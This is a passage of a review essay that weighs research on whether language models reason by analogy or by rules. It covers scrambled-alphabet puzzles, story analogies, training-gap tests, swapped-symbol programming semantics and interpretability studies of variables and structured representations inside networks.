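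The response they printed in 2024 to the q a h v puzzle shows how the model and the code interpreter divide the work. The model first wrote code to look up the position of every letter in the source. The interpreter returned 12, 13, 14 and 15 for q a h v, and 12, 13, 14 and 17 for q a h m (Python counts from zero). The model concluded from these numbers that the last letter moves forward two places. It then wrote code to add 2 to the position of f, and the interpreter returned k w b t.

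Webb and colleagues say that GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions, but in this example the interpreter also applied the rule to the target. Still, the model found the rule, decided to use code and wrote the code, all without being told to. The model identified what the two cases share, which is the step that makes this an analogy, and the interpreter made the lookups and addition reliable.

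Unlike a checker, the interpreter cannot catch a bad analogy. If the model wrongly decides that the rule is "swap the second and fourth letters", the interpreter will still swap them. The weakness of routing is that it relies on the model's judgment about when to use the interpreter. On ten puzzles that extended a sequence at a spacing of 2, the system got nine wrong. In those nine, the model assumed the spacing was 1 instead of running code to measure it. In the tenth, it ran the code and got the answer right.

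Webb and colleagues also defend the conversion to numbers by noting that people often recast unfamiliar problems as familiar ones. That seems right, but it partly supports their critics. Once the strings have become 5 6 7 8 and 5 6 7 9, the puzzle is a kind that any language model has seen many times. The system had learned to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, which is a useful skill but a different one from solving the unfamiliar problem directly.

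### Five models on the same alphabet in 2026

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old, so the experiments above are weak evidence about current models. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave the scrambled puzzles to five models from different companies. Each model attempted 100 puzzles for each of the six changes at each spacing, or 1,200 in total, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the official one exactly.

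| Model | Spacing 1 | Spacing 2 | Weakest change at spacing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.17% | 97.33% | Extend sequence, 93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% | Fix sequence, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% | Sort, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% | Fix sequence, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% | Fix sequence, 7% |

GPT-5.4 made 5 mistakes in 600 puzzles at a spacing of 1 and 16 at a spacing of 2. The 97 people whom Webb and colleagues had recruited online scored 51.5% at the wider spacing. Four of the five models beat that score, and GLM-5.3 fell well short of it. Long and colleagues tested no people themselves and use the human score only for context.

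The best result is evidence that difficulty with scrambled alphabets is not a permanent limit of language models. It also bears on hybrids. Long and colleagues describe how much reasoning effort they allowed GPT-5.4, but mention no code tool. If GPT-5.4 had none, a single network writing out its steps did far better than GPT-4 with an interpreter on the same alphabet and the same six changes.

The low scores are harder to interpret. Qwen3.8-27B got 3% on fixing a sequence at the wider spacing but averaged about 75% on the other five changes, which would be odd if it could not handle the alphabet. Exact-match scoring may partly explain the low scores. In the 2024 data, GPT-4 with code got this change wrong on all ten puzzles at a spacing of 2, but every answer followed a valid alternative rule. A model that consistently applied such a rule would score near zero while reasoning sensibly. Long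 and colleagues did not sort the errors this way, so their figures don't show whether this explains the low scores.

They acknowledge other limits. Every puzzle used the same scrambled alphabet, so the scores may not carry over to a different one. That alphabet has also been public since 2023, so the models may have already been familiar with it, which scrambling was meant to prevent. Webb and colleagues had tried a second alphabet in 2024 and got nearly identical results, and the same check would have been easy here. However, the five models' scores varied widely, which suggests that having seen the alphabet is not enough to solve the puzzles.

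The comparison did not match computing budgets either. GPT-5.4 ran at three effort settings, and the others ran only at their providers' defaults. At its lowest setting, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at a spacing of 1, slightly behind Kimi-K3, so the order of the top two depends on the setting. Slower models did not reliably score higher. GLM-5.3 took 63.8 seconds per puzzle and had the lowest score, while GPT-5.4 at high effort took 11.4 seconds.

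### Analogies between stories

Letter strings leave out most of what makes analogies useful, including choosing which past case to use. To study this, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 a classic problem from psychology in 2022. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 found this solution only after reading a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of his army along separate roads.

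When two irrelevant stories accompanied the one about the general, GPT-3 went back to its original, worse answer. When prompted to consider the earlier stories, it picked out the one about the general and solved the problem. People show the same pattern. These were a handful of single trials, but they suggest that GPT-3 could use a relevant story when directed to it and was poor at finding one unprompted.

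Most later work asks a model which of two stories is more analogous to a source story, usually with a set of 18 problems by Gentner and colleagues. In one problem, a teacher in the source story asks for a raise, the principal raises only his own salary, and the teacher burns down the principal's office in revenge. The model then reads two stories about a sailor who wants leave. In one, the captain takes a holiday but refuses leave to everyone else, and the sailor blows up the captain's cabin in revenge. In the other, the sailor blows up the cabin out of impatience before the captain announces anything. Both stories have the same people and events, but only the first matches the source story's causes.

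In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) ran each problem 100 times per model, with the right answer first in half of the runs. People choose correctly 84.7% of the time. GPT-4o scored 82.3%, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 85.4%, and the 8-billion version scored 65.3%. When the models first wrote themselves hints about the stories, GPT-4o's score rose to 88.5% and the larger Llama's to 91.5%.

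There are two reasons not to read much into these scores. BERT, a much older and simpler network, turns each story into a list of numbers. Choosing the sailor story whose numbers were closest to the teacher story's gave the right answer in 78% of the problems, so the wording offers many clues to the answer. Lewis and Mitchell had suspected this because the correct story often follows the source sentence by sentence. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this parallel, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%, although 18 problems are too few to show that the rewriting lowered GPT-4's accuracy more than people's.

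They also found that GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on only 13 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order. GPT-4's sensitivity to order casts some doubt on the gain from hints, since the hint-writing prompt that Inani and colleagues printed puts the correct story first.

McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, set a harder task. Two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. In one analogous pair, a business owner is glad of the hardships of starting the business, and a young presenter in a village grows stronger with every setback. Given one story, a model had to score 20 others by how well they matched it, and some of the wrong ones resembled the first story on the surface. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had a mean average precision of about 0.82, where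 1 means that every true match ranks above every other story. Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters scored about 0.35.

Small models like these are where a separate component for analogy might help most. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, built one called YARN on the ideas behind structure mapping. Critics of the Structure-Mapping Engine had complained that people wrote its descriptions by hand. In YARN a language model writes them, in three stages:

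1. The model breaks each story into short events, such as "Johnny had too many projects".
2. It gives each event more general labels, such as "tasks workload" for its meaning and "struggle" for its effect on the main character.
3. A conventional program pairs the events of one story with those of another, one to one, by how similar the labels are, and picks the story with the best total.

Khojasteh and colleagues compared this with the same model choosing a story by itself. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-8B, first on very short stories with four options, then on longer proverb stories with two options. "Near" means the correct story resembles the source on the surface, and "far" means it does not.

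| | Short stories | Proverbs, near | Proverbs, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guessing** | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| **Model alone, direct answer** | 37 | 52 | 52 |
| **Model alone, reasoning in steps** | 41 | 79 | 42 |
| **Pairing program, no labels** | 17 | 67 | 24 |
| **Pairing program, both labels** | 46 | 63 | 47 |

Without labels, the pairing program did worse than guessing on far analogies, because it compared the wording of events and so chose whichever story used similar words. Adding the labels fixed most of this problem. On the short stories, the full system did better than the model alone. The improvement was larger with Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 28% to 45%.

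On far analogies, which depend most on matching relations, the system with labels still did no better than chance. The pairing program is limited by the quality of its labels, and the same small model that struggled with the stories writes them. Khojasteh and colleagues did not try YARN with a stronger model, which would presumably write better labels but would also benefit less from the help.

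## Experiments on rule-following in language models

A language model can give the answer a rule requires without applying the rule. Suppose the shop's clerk has refunded hundreds of unopened items within 30 days of purchase, and a customer brings one back on day 12. The clerk may apply the rule or remember that similar requests succeeded, and the customer gets a refund either way. On day 31 the two methods give different answers, because the most similar past requests, from days 29 and 30, ended in refunds, but the rule no longer allows one. To find out which method a language model uses, experimenters need to test it on cases like day 31.

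### Holes in a table of sums

One way to get such cases is to control what the model sees in training. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) took the 10,000 sums a + b in which both numbers are from 0 to 99. They trained GPT-2 on all of them except the 441 in which both numbers are from 40 to 60, then tested it on those 441. As a control, they trained the same model on a random 70% of the sums, and it got all the others right.

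With the block removed from the training data, GPT-2 still answered correctly near the block's edges, where it had seen neighbouring sums, but failed towards the middle. When the block was only 10 wide, every missing sum had a neighbour close by, and GPT-2 no longer failed in the middle. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 also failed on sums inside removed blocks. If a model had learned how to add, its accuracy would not depend on which sums were missing, so this is good evidence that these models relied on similar cases.

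The result is harder to interpret when the model writes out its steps. GPT-2 then got 42 + 43 right but failed on 47 + 48, which requires the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. The model had seen 4 + 4 = 8 in sums such as 14 + 24, but it had never seen 4 + 4 + 1, because every sum with two fours in the tens column was in the block left out of training. Hu and colleagues count this as a failure to learn the rule. But they also say that a rule-follower may memorise basic steps if there are few enough for a training set to cover, and column addition has only 200 (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry). One could equally say that the model had learned the procedure but not all of its basic steps.

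Hu and colleagues then put a Python program for column addition in the prompt and trained models to quote the line they were applying at each step. The training sums had at most five digits. Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% after training on written steps alone. GPT-3.5, trained on only 100 examples, scored over 95% on twelve-digit sums. Most of the remaining errors were slips in which the models chose the right line of the program but carried it out wrongly, for example by deleting two digits from a list instead of one. Hu and colleagues compare this to people who copy a digit wrongly or forget to carry. In a sequel, *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (2025), Hu, Kang and colleagues used 88 rule-following tasks and found that the skill carried over to new ones.

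### A missing case that its neighbours get wrong

A network that fails a gap test after one round of training might still be able to learn the rule. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, looked for a gap that no method based on similarity could fill. The task was to predict the next values of a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray hid the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns throughout training.

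Suppose the hidden pattern is 111. It has an odd number of 1s, so the right answer is 1. The closest patterns, 110, 101 and 011, each have two 1s, so their answer is 0. A method that copies the answers of the nearest cases must therefore answer 0, and Gray proves that several standard families of similarity methods fail in this way.

The training data still contained indirect evidence about the hidden pattern, because the network had to predict four steps in a row and a wrong prediction for that pattern caused errors in later cells that were checked during training. After short training, 8 of 80 runs recovered the missing entry. Longer training on patterns that had failed at first succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. When the network predicted only one step at a time, it never recovered the missing entries.

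So a small transformer can learn a rule that its nearest examples contradict. Gray leaves open how often this happens when developers train large models on ordinary text. It may depend on what else is in the data. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) describes small transformers that learned two rules for continuing sequences. A small amount of data from one rule could stop a model from generalizing the other, but a large amount could make up for a shortage of examples.

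The scoring method can also change the conclusion drawn from a gap test. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) reports training models on visual pattern puzzles with whole rules left out. In one layout, the models predicted 96.88% of the symbols correctly but chose the right answer 45.31% of the time. Scoring by symbol alone would have made it look as though they had nearly mastered a rule they had never seen.

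### Pepulativeness or pepulativity

Only a model's developers can remove examples from its training data, and for a large commercial model they would have to retrain it. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, an older open model whose training text is public. They left it unchanged and built competing models from the same data.

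English turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* mostly take *-ity* (availability), those in *-ish* take *-ness* (selfishness), and those in *-ive* and *-ous* go either way. Hofmann and colleagues fitted two older models from psychology and linguistics to the words in GPT-J's training text. One forms rules, such as "use *-ity* after *-tive*", and applies the most accurate rule that fits. The other stores all the words and picks the ending whose words are, taken together, most similar to the new one. They ran each model twice, once counting every distinct word equally and once counting every occurrence, so that common words weighed more. They then invented 50 adjectives for each ending and measured how often each model agreed with GPT-J:

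| Adjective ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, distinct words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***-able*** | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| ***-ish*** | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| ***-ive*** | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| ***-ous*** | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The regular endings cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both models always make the same choice for them. Earlier research could not distinguish the accounts either, because it mostly used regular grammatical patterns, such as subject-verb agreement.

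The models differ on the invented word "pepulative". The rule model gives "pepulativity". The analogy model that counts occurrences gives "pepulativeness", because the stored word "manipulative" is very similar and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, against 26 for "manipulativity". GPT-J also preferred "pepulativeness".

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J works by analogy, but the table supports this less strongly than they suggest. With 50 words per ending, the analogy model beats the best rule model by about one word for *-ive*, a difference that is not statistically significant, and by about two for *-ous*. Even the best model disagrees with GPT-J on about 30% of these words, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

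Hofmann and colleagues' second piece of evidence is that, among real nouns, GPT-J was more confident about frequent ones than rare ones for every ending, even those with almost no exceptions. If a rule produces "selfishness", it shouldn't matter how often the word appeared in training, so they infer that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule. The effect shows that GPT-J stored individual words, but a network could store the words it has seen and still have a rule for those it hasn't.

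People seem to rely on analogy here too, so it would be odd to call it a failure. When 22 English speakers chose endings for the invented adjectives, the analogy model that counted distinct words matched them best, with 76% for *-ive* and 64% for *-ous*. GPT-J matched people less well, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority on only 44% and 40%. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the gap to people weighing how many different words follow a pattern, while the language models weigh how often each word occurs.

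### New numbers in old problems

When a problem has a clear right answer, experimenters can keep the rule and change the other details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from a popular set of school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same reasoning required.

Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing numbers hurt more than changing names. For 21 of them, the score on the originals was near the high end of the range of scores on the new versions. One likely reason is that some of the originals were in the training data. Accuracy also fell as the problems gained more clauses. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were replicating reasoning steps from their training data and not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

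But GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, did almost as well on the new versions as on the originals. Sensitivity to names and numbers was therefore not a general feature of language models, even in 2024.

The largest drops, up to 65%, came from adding a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. For example, a question about the price of 12 notebooks might mention that three of them have blue covers. A model that subtracts three may do the arithmetic perfectly, but it has misjudged which facts matter, a problem that Davies and Russell's determination rules were meant to solve. A pupil who assumes that every number in a school problem must be used could make the same mistake.

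Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, changed the form of the problem much more. They asked for the shortest time needed to finish a task when some steps can overlap, and posed the same problems in plain English, as a graph and as computer code. Small models trained on graphs or code did well in those forms but did not reliably improve on the English version, although the procedure was identical.

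The order of training made a large difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 78.2% on the English problems after training on graphs and then on English, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on English alone and 43.1% after training in the reverse order. Lin and colleagues describe the successful transfer as an analogy in Gentner's sense. If that is right, a model may need analogy to recognise that a rule it knows applies to a problem in an unfamiliar form.

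### Long puzzles and long sums

A problem can also be made longer without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They stated the rules in the prompt, ran 25 attempts at each size, and checked every move with a simulator.

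Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they had room for more. Giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

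Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied with several objections, one of which is decisive for some of the River Crossing results. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a boat that holds three, with rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues counted the models' answers to those versions as failures.

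Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. Listing the moves for 15 disks at about ten tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per move would take more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. But most models failed before nine disks, which need only 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early on their own, since some wrote that they were cutting the list short.

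A simpler explanation for much of the collapse is that small errors add up. A solver that knows the rule and gets each move right 99.9% of the time has an 88% chance of completing 127 moves without a mistake, but only a 36% chance of completing 1,023. Few people who understand the puzzle could write out 1,023 moves by hand without a slip. A steep fall in success as solutions get longer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the rule, though it is good evidence that the model should not be relied on to carry it out. Random slips do not explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew. Lawsen's suggestion fits that result better.

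Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled the program. Even so, the result suggests the approach that worked for GPT-4 on letter strings, in which the model supplies the rule and an interpreter carries it out.

The same split appears in a study of newer models. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually wrote a short Python script, and it made errors when it skipped the script or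 miscopied the result.

Two kinds of mistake account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one kind, the model misaligns the numbers, as if one had shifted a few places. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three.

In the other kind of error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Somebody applying the carry rule exactly would have no more trouble with 9 and 10 than with 5 and 15, so errors that cluster at the boundary look more like the result of estimating the column's sum. Models write answers from left to right, so unless they work the sum out first, they have to predict whether a column will receive a carry before they reach the column that produces it.

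These carrying errors seem to be independent of one another, so they accumulate as slips in a long puzzle do. In a 100-digit sum, about 19 columns have digits that add up to 9 or 10. A model that had a 2% chance of misjudging each one would avoid every carrying error about 68% of the time.

### When plus means minus

A harder test is to supply a rule that contradicts what the model has learned. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, did this with support from CosmicAI, a US institute for AI in astronomy. They wrote out complete formal rules for a small programming language and asked 11 models for the final values of a program's variables. In one version of the rules, familiar symbols traded meanings, so that + meant subtraction and − meant addition. In another, characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly ever occur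 in training text, replaced the usual symbols. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the models on short programs written by people:

| Model | Usual symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning in steps** | 75 | 56 | 3 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B** | 93 | 72 | 21 |
| **o3-mini** | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 99 | 94 | 79 |
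| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 100 | 94 | 97 |

Habit could not help with the unfamiliar symbols in the middle column, so a model that got 72% of those programs right must have used the supplied rules to a large extent. The same model fell to 21% on swapped meanings, in the last column, because it failed to set aside what + usually means. Thimmaiah and colleagues also checked that the models could read the notation, and most matched rules to their descriptions almost perfectly.

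Passing this test is stronger evidence than passing the others, because nearly every program in the training text points to the wrong answer, much as the neighbours of Gray's hidden pattern did. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is hard to explain as imitation of similar programs. But on computer-generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, it scored 69% with the usual symbols and 26% with swapped meanings. Even on the short programs, the best score was 35% when models had to list every rule they applied and every intermediate state.

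Models have more chances to make mistakes in long answers, so Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked for much shorter ones in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. The model only had to predict whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke. For example, dividing by zero is an error, so if * and / trade meanings, i * 0 breaks the rule and i / 0 is harmless. The open-source coding models they tested still relied on the usual meanings and did especially badly under both changes of symbols. Output length cannot be the main reason for these failures, although accuracy fell on longer and more complex programs.

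People also struggle to suppress habits. They are slower and make more mistakes when they have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They have similar trouble with syllogisms whose conclusions are valid but unbelievable. A person or a model may therefore know a rule and still make an error when the symbols are swapped.

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and Marinov and colleagues did not test the leading commercial ones. Scrambled-alphabet puzzles, which also require models to follow a stated order instead of a familiar one, suggest that the weakness has shrunk in the most advanced models. GPT-5.4 solved 97% of the harder puzzles in 2026. However, the puzzles take only a few steps, so they don't show whether newer models can follow an unfamiliar rule through hundreds of lines of code.

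## Studies of the inner workings of neural networks

Gemini 2.5 Pro ran short programs correctly even when + meant subtraction. This suggests that it could follow an unfamiliar rule, but doesn't show how it did so. The mechanism matters when deciding whether to build a hybrid. If a trained network already compares cases and applies rules to symbols, a separate logical part adds no new kind of reasoning, though it might add something else, such as a guarantee that the answers are correct. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks for variables, relations and rules.

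### Reading a network's activity and changing it

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token, at every layer, as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Within a layer, components called attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and neurons then process each position separately. The resulting vectors are the internal activity that researchers study.

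Probing is one way to read information out of this activity. Suppose a shop's model decides refund requests, and a researcher wants to know whether the model represents that a request came after day 30. The researcher collects the vectors from many requests and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the late requests from the others. If the probe works on new requests, the vectors contain that information. Another method, representational similarity analysis, checks whether the vectors for late requests resemble one another more than they resemble the vectors for other requests.

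The other method changes the activity and observes the effect. In patching, the researcher saves a vector while the model handles a request from day 12, then inserts it at the same place while the model handles one from day 31. If the model now grants the refund, that part of the network affects the decision. Researchers also remove components and see whether the answer changes.

Probing alone can mislead, because a probe may find information that the model never uses, or may succeed for an uninteresting reason. McGovern and colleagues tested small Llama models on parallel phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons. The task was to take one phrase, such as "satiety might thirst", and pick out the phrases parallel to it, such as "strength might be weakened". Probes reached a mean average precision of 0.93, while the same models scored below 0.18 when prompted. The probes may mostly have picked up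 position, since ranking the phrases only by how close together they were in the sermon scored 0.98. The prompts listed the candidates in random order, which hid their positions. On a second task, which used stories that share a proverb, position was no help, and probes and prompts both scored about 0.35.

Researchers outside a company need public weights to use either method, so nearly all of these results come from models much weaker than the strongest of 2026. The difference can be large. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.9 on the sermon task when simply asked.

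### Variables inside Llama 3

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for rules inside Llama 3 70B using about the simplest task that seems to need one. For example, the model might read "bell fork bell" and "lamp road lamp", and then have to supply the word after "tree song". Both examples follow the pattern ABA, so the answer is "tree". If the examples had been "bell fork fork" and "lamp road road", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "song". The experimenters chose the words at random, so word associations from the training text could not help. The model got 95% right.

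The task is a small analogy, since the solver carries a pattern from known cases to a new one, but the pattern itself is a rule with variables. Yang and colleagues found three stages:

1. **Abstraction.** In early layers, certain attention heads connect the last word of each complete example to the earlier word that matches it. Their output mainly represents the word's role, A or B, and not the word itself.
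2. **Rule induction.** In middle layers, other heads use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. **Retrieval.** In later layers, further heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

The evidence for the first stage comes from patching. "Bell fork bell" and "fork bell bell" both end in "bell", which has role A in the first and role B in the second. When Yang and colleagues copied the early heads' output from one context into the other, the model's prediction shifted toward the answer that the other rule would give. Because the last word was the same in both, the copied activity must have carried its role. Removing the most important heads of any one stage quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the least important heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost all of them were removed.

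The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the output of the early and middle heads still contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why the subject matter of a problem affects how well models reason about it. They patched only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain why it fails on the other 5%.

### Training data and the rule a network learns

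Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns, ABA and ABB, to find out when variables form. To test this, they took the network's activity at the last word of the example, subtracted the average activity for ABA and added the average for ABB. They then counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give.

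With 200 training examples, the answer almost never switched, and with 100,000 it always did. A network trained on a 100-word vocabulary switched 5% of the time, while networks trained on 500 or more words nearly always switched. Adding eight more rules to the 100-word training set raised the switching rate to 95%.

Some networks that failed this test still did well on the task. In one version of the training data, each word appeared only in role A or only in role B. Networks trained on it answered new examples of the same type almost perfectly, but their answers hardly ever switched. They had apparently learned which role each word takes. When Li and Webb reversed the words' roles, the networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed. An ordinary test score could not have distinguished these networks from ones that had learned the rule.

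Networks with small vocabularies developed variables when trained long after reaching high accuracy, which fits Gray's finding that longer training can recover a missing rule. Network design seemed to matter little, since even a network without attention heads developed variables every time. This is evidence against Marcus's suspicion that symbol manipulation has to be partly innate, at least for a learner with millions of varied examples. But these small networks reproduced only the abstraction stage. They applied the rule to new words by a different mechanism from Llama's, so the study does not explain how the rest of Llama's procedure arose.

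### Replacing a network's activity with an equation

A more ambitious test is to write down the symbolic structure a network is hypothesized to contain and replace the network's own activity with it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

Vectors seem badly suited to structure. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding together vectors for the three words, "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. In 1990 Paul Smolensky, who is also one of the researchers on the new study, proposed a solution. Each element, or filler, is paired with its position, or role, such as subject or object. The vector for the whole structure is:

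E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table of numbers. Σ adds the tables for all the pairs. W and b are the same for every input and convert the total into the final vector E.

For example, suppose the letters A and C have the values 1 and 3, the first position is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), and we leave out W and b. The list C A becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and A C becomes (1, 3). Adding the letters' values without the positions would give 4 for both lists.

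Smolensky had proposed this as a way to design networks. McCoy and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks arrive at it by themselves, and tested this in three steps:

1. They stated which fillers and roles an input contains.
2. They adjusted the vectors in the equation until its output matched the network's activity as closely as possible on sample inputs.
3. They replaced the network's activity with the equation's output on new inputs, let the rest of the network continue, and counted the correct answers.

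The equation is very restricted, so the substitution might not have worked. The first tests used small networks that reverse lists of letters. When the roles recorded each letter's position from both ends, the substitution preserved at least 99.98% of answers in all ten networks. It did badly when all letters shared one role. Having more roles to adjust was not enough, since a scheme with 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than the both-ends scheme, which had 21.

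The main experiment used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three ways of rewriting English sentences. McCoy and colleagues replaced the activity in all 25 layers at every token that varied between problems, leaving only the activity at the fixed text of the prompt unchanged. Roles specific to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object", gave the best results. With the equation, the model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

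They then edited parts of the structure. To change "the economists stopped the polite tourists" into "the polite economists stopped the tourists", they subtracted the contribution of "polite" as an adjective on the object and added its contribution as an adjective on the subject. The words in the prompt stayed the same, but the model usually answered as if it had read the second sentence. These are some of the results:

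| Edit to the internal activity | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Replace a number, turning −2 + 3 × −4 into −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
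| Average over all 31 types of edit | 90.3% |

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model has a general way of combining words and roles or a separate code for every pair, such as "scientist as subject". They left some pairs out when fitting the equation. In five of the six tasks, all but arithmetic, the equation still predicted the activity for the missing pairs far better than it could have if each pair had its own arbitrary code.

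This is strong evidence that the model encodes its input as structured combinations of parts and that its answers depend on this structure. It is much weaker evidence about inference, because the equation describes how the model represents "no polite agents are painters" but not how the network's layers compute what follows from it. McCoy and colleagues leave that process to future work. The Structure-Mapping Engine also shows that a system can use symbolic structure without performing logical inference.

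### Relations that change with the form of the question

Other studies have varied the format of a problem as well as its words, and found less abstraction. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) searched Llama 3.1 for activity that represents a relation the same way however the question presents it. For example, "opposite" might appear in a list of English pairs, a list of French pairs or a multiple-choice question. For verbal relations such as "opposite", they found a few attention heads whose output depended mostly on the relation.

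They found no such head for "next" and "previous". The best head scored 0.16 for these relations, compared with 0.75 for the verbal ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The 70-billion-parameter model still correctly answered 98% of questions about familiar lists, such as which day follows Monday. It may have stored each list separately, without a general representation of "next". If so, it should do badly on letter-string puzzles with scrambled alphabets, and it did. It got 35% right with the normal alphabet and none with ten or more letters out of place.

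Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects only simple, linear representations, so the model might encode "next" in a way they could not see. GPT-5.4's high scores on scrambled alphabets also suggest that stronger models have either a general notion of "next" or a good substitute, but outsiders cannot inspect GPT-5.4 to find out which.

A follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), compared two ways of identifying important attention heads in four models. Patching finds the heads that affect the answer, while similarity analysis finds the heads that represent a relation independently of format. If a model solved analogies using its most abstract representations, the two methods should identify many of the same heads. The top 20 heads from each method had at most four in common in any model, and none in Llama 3.1 70B.

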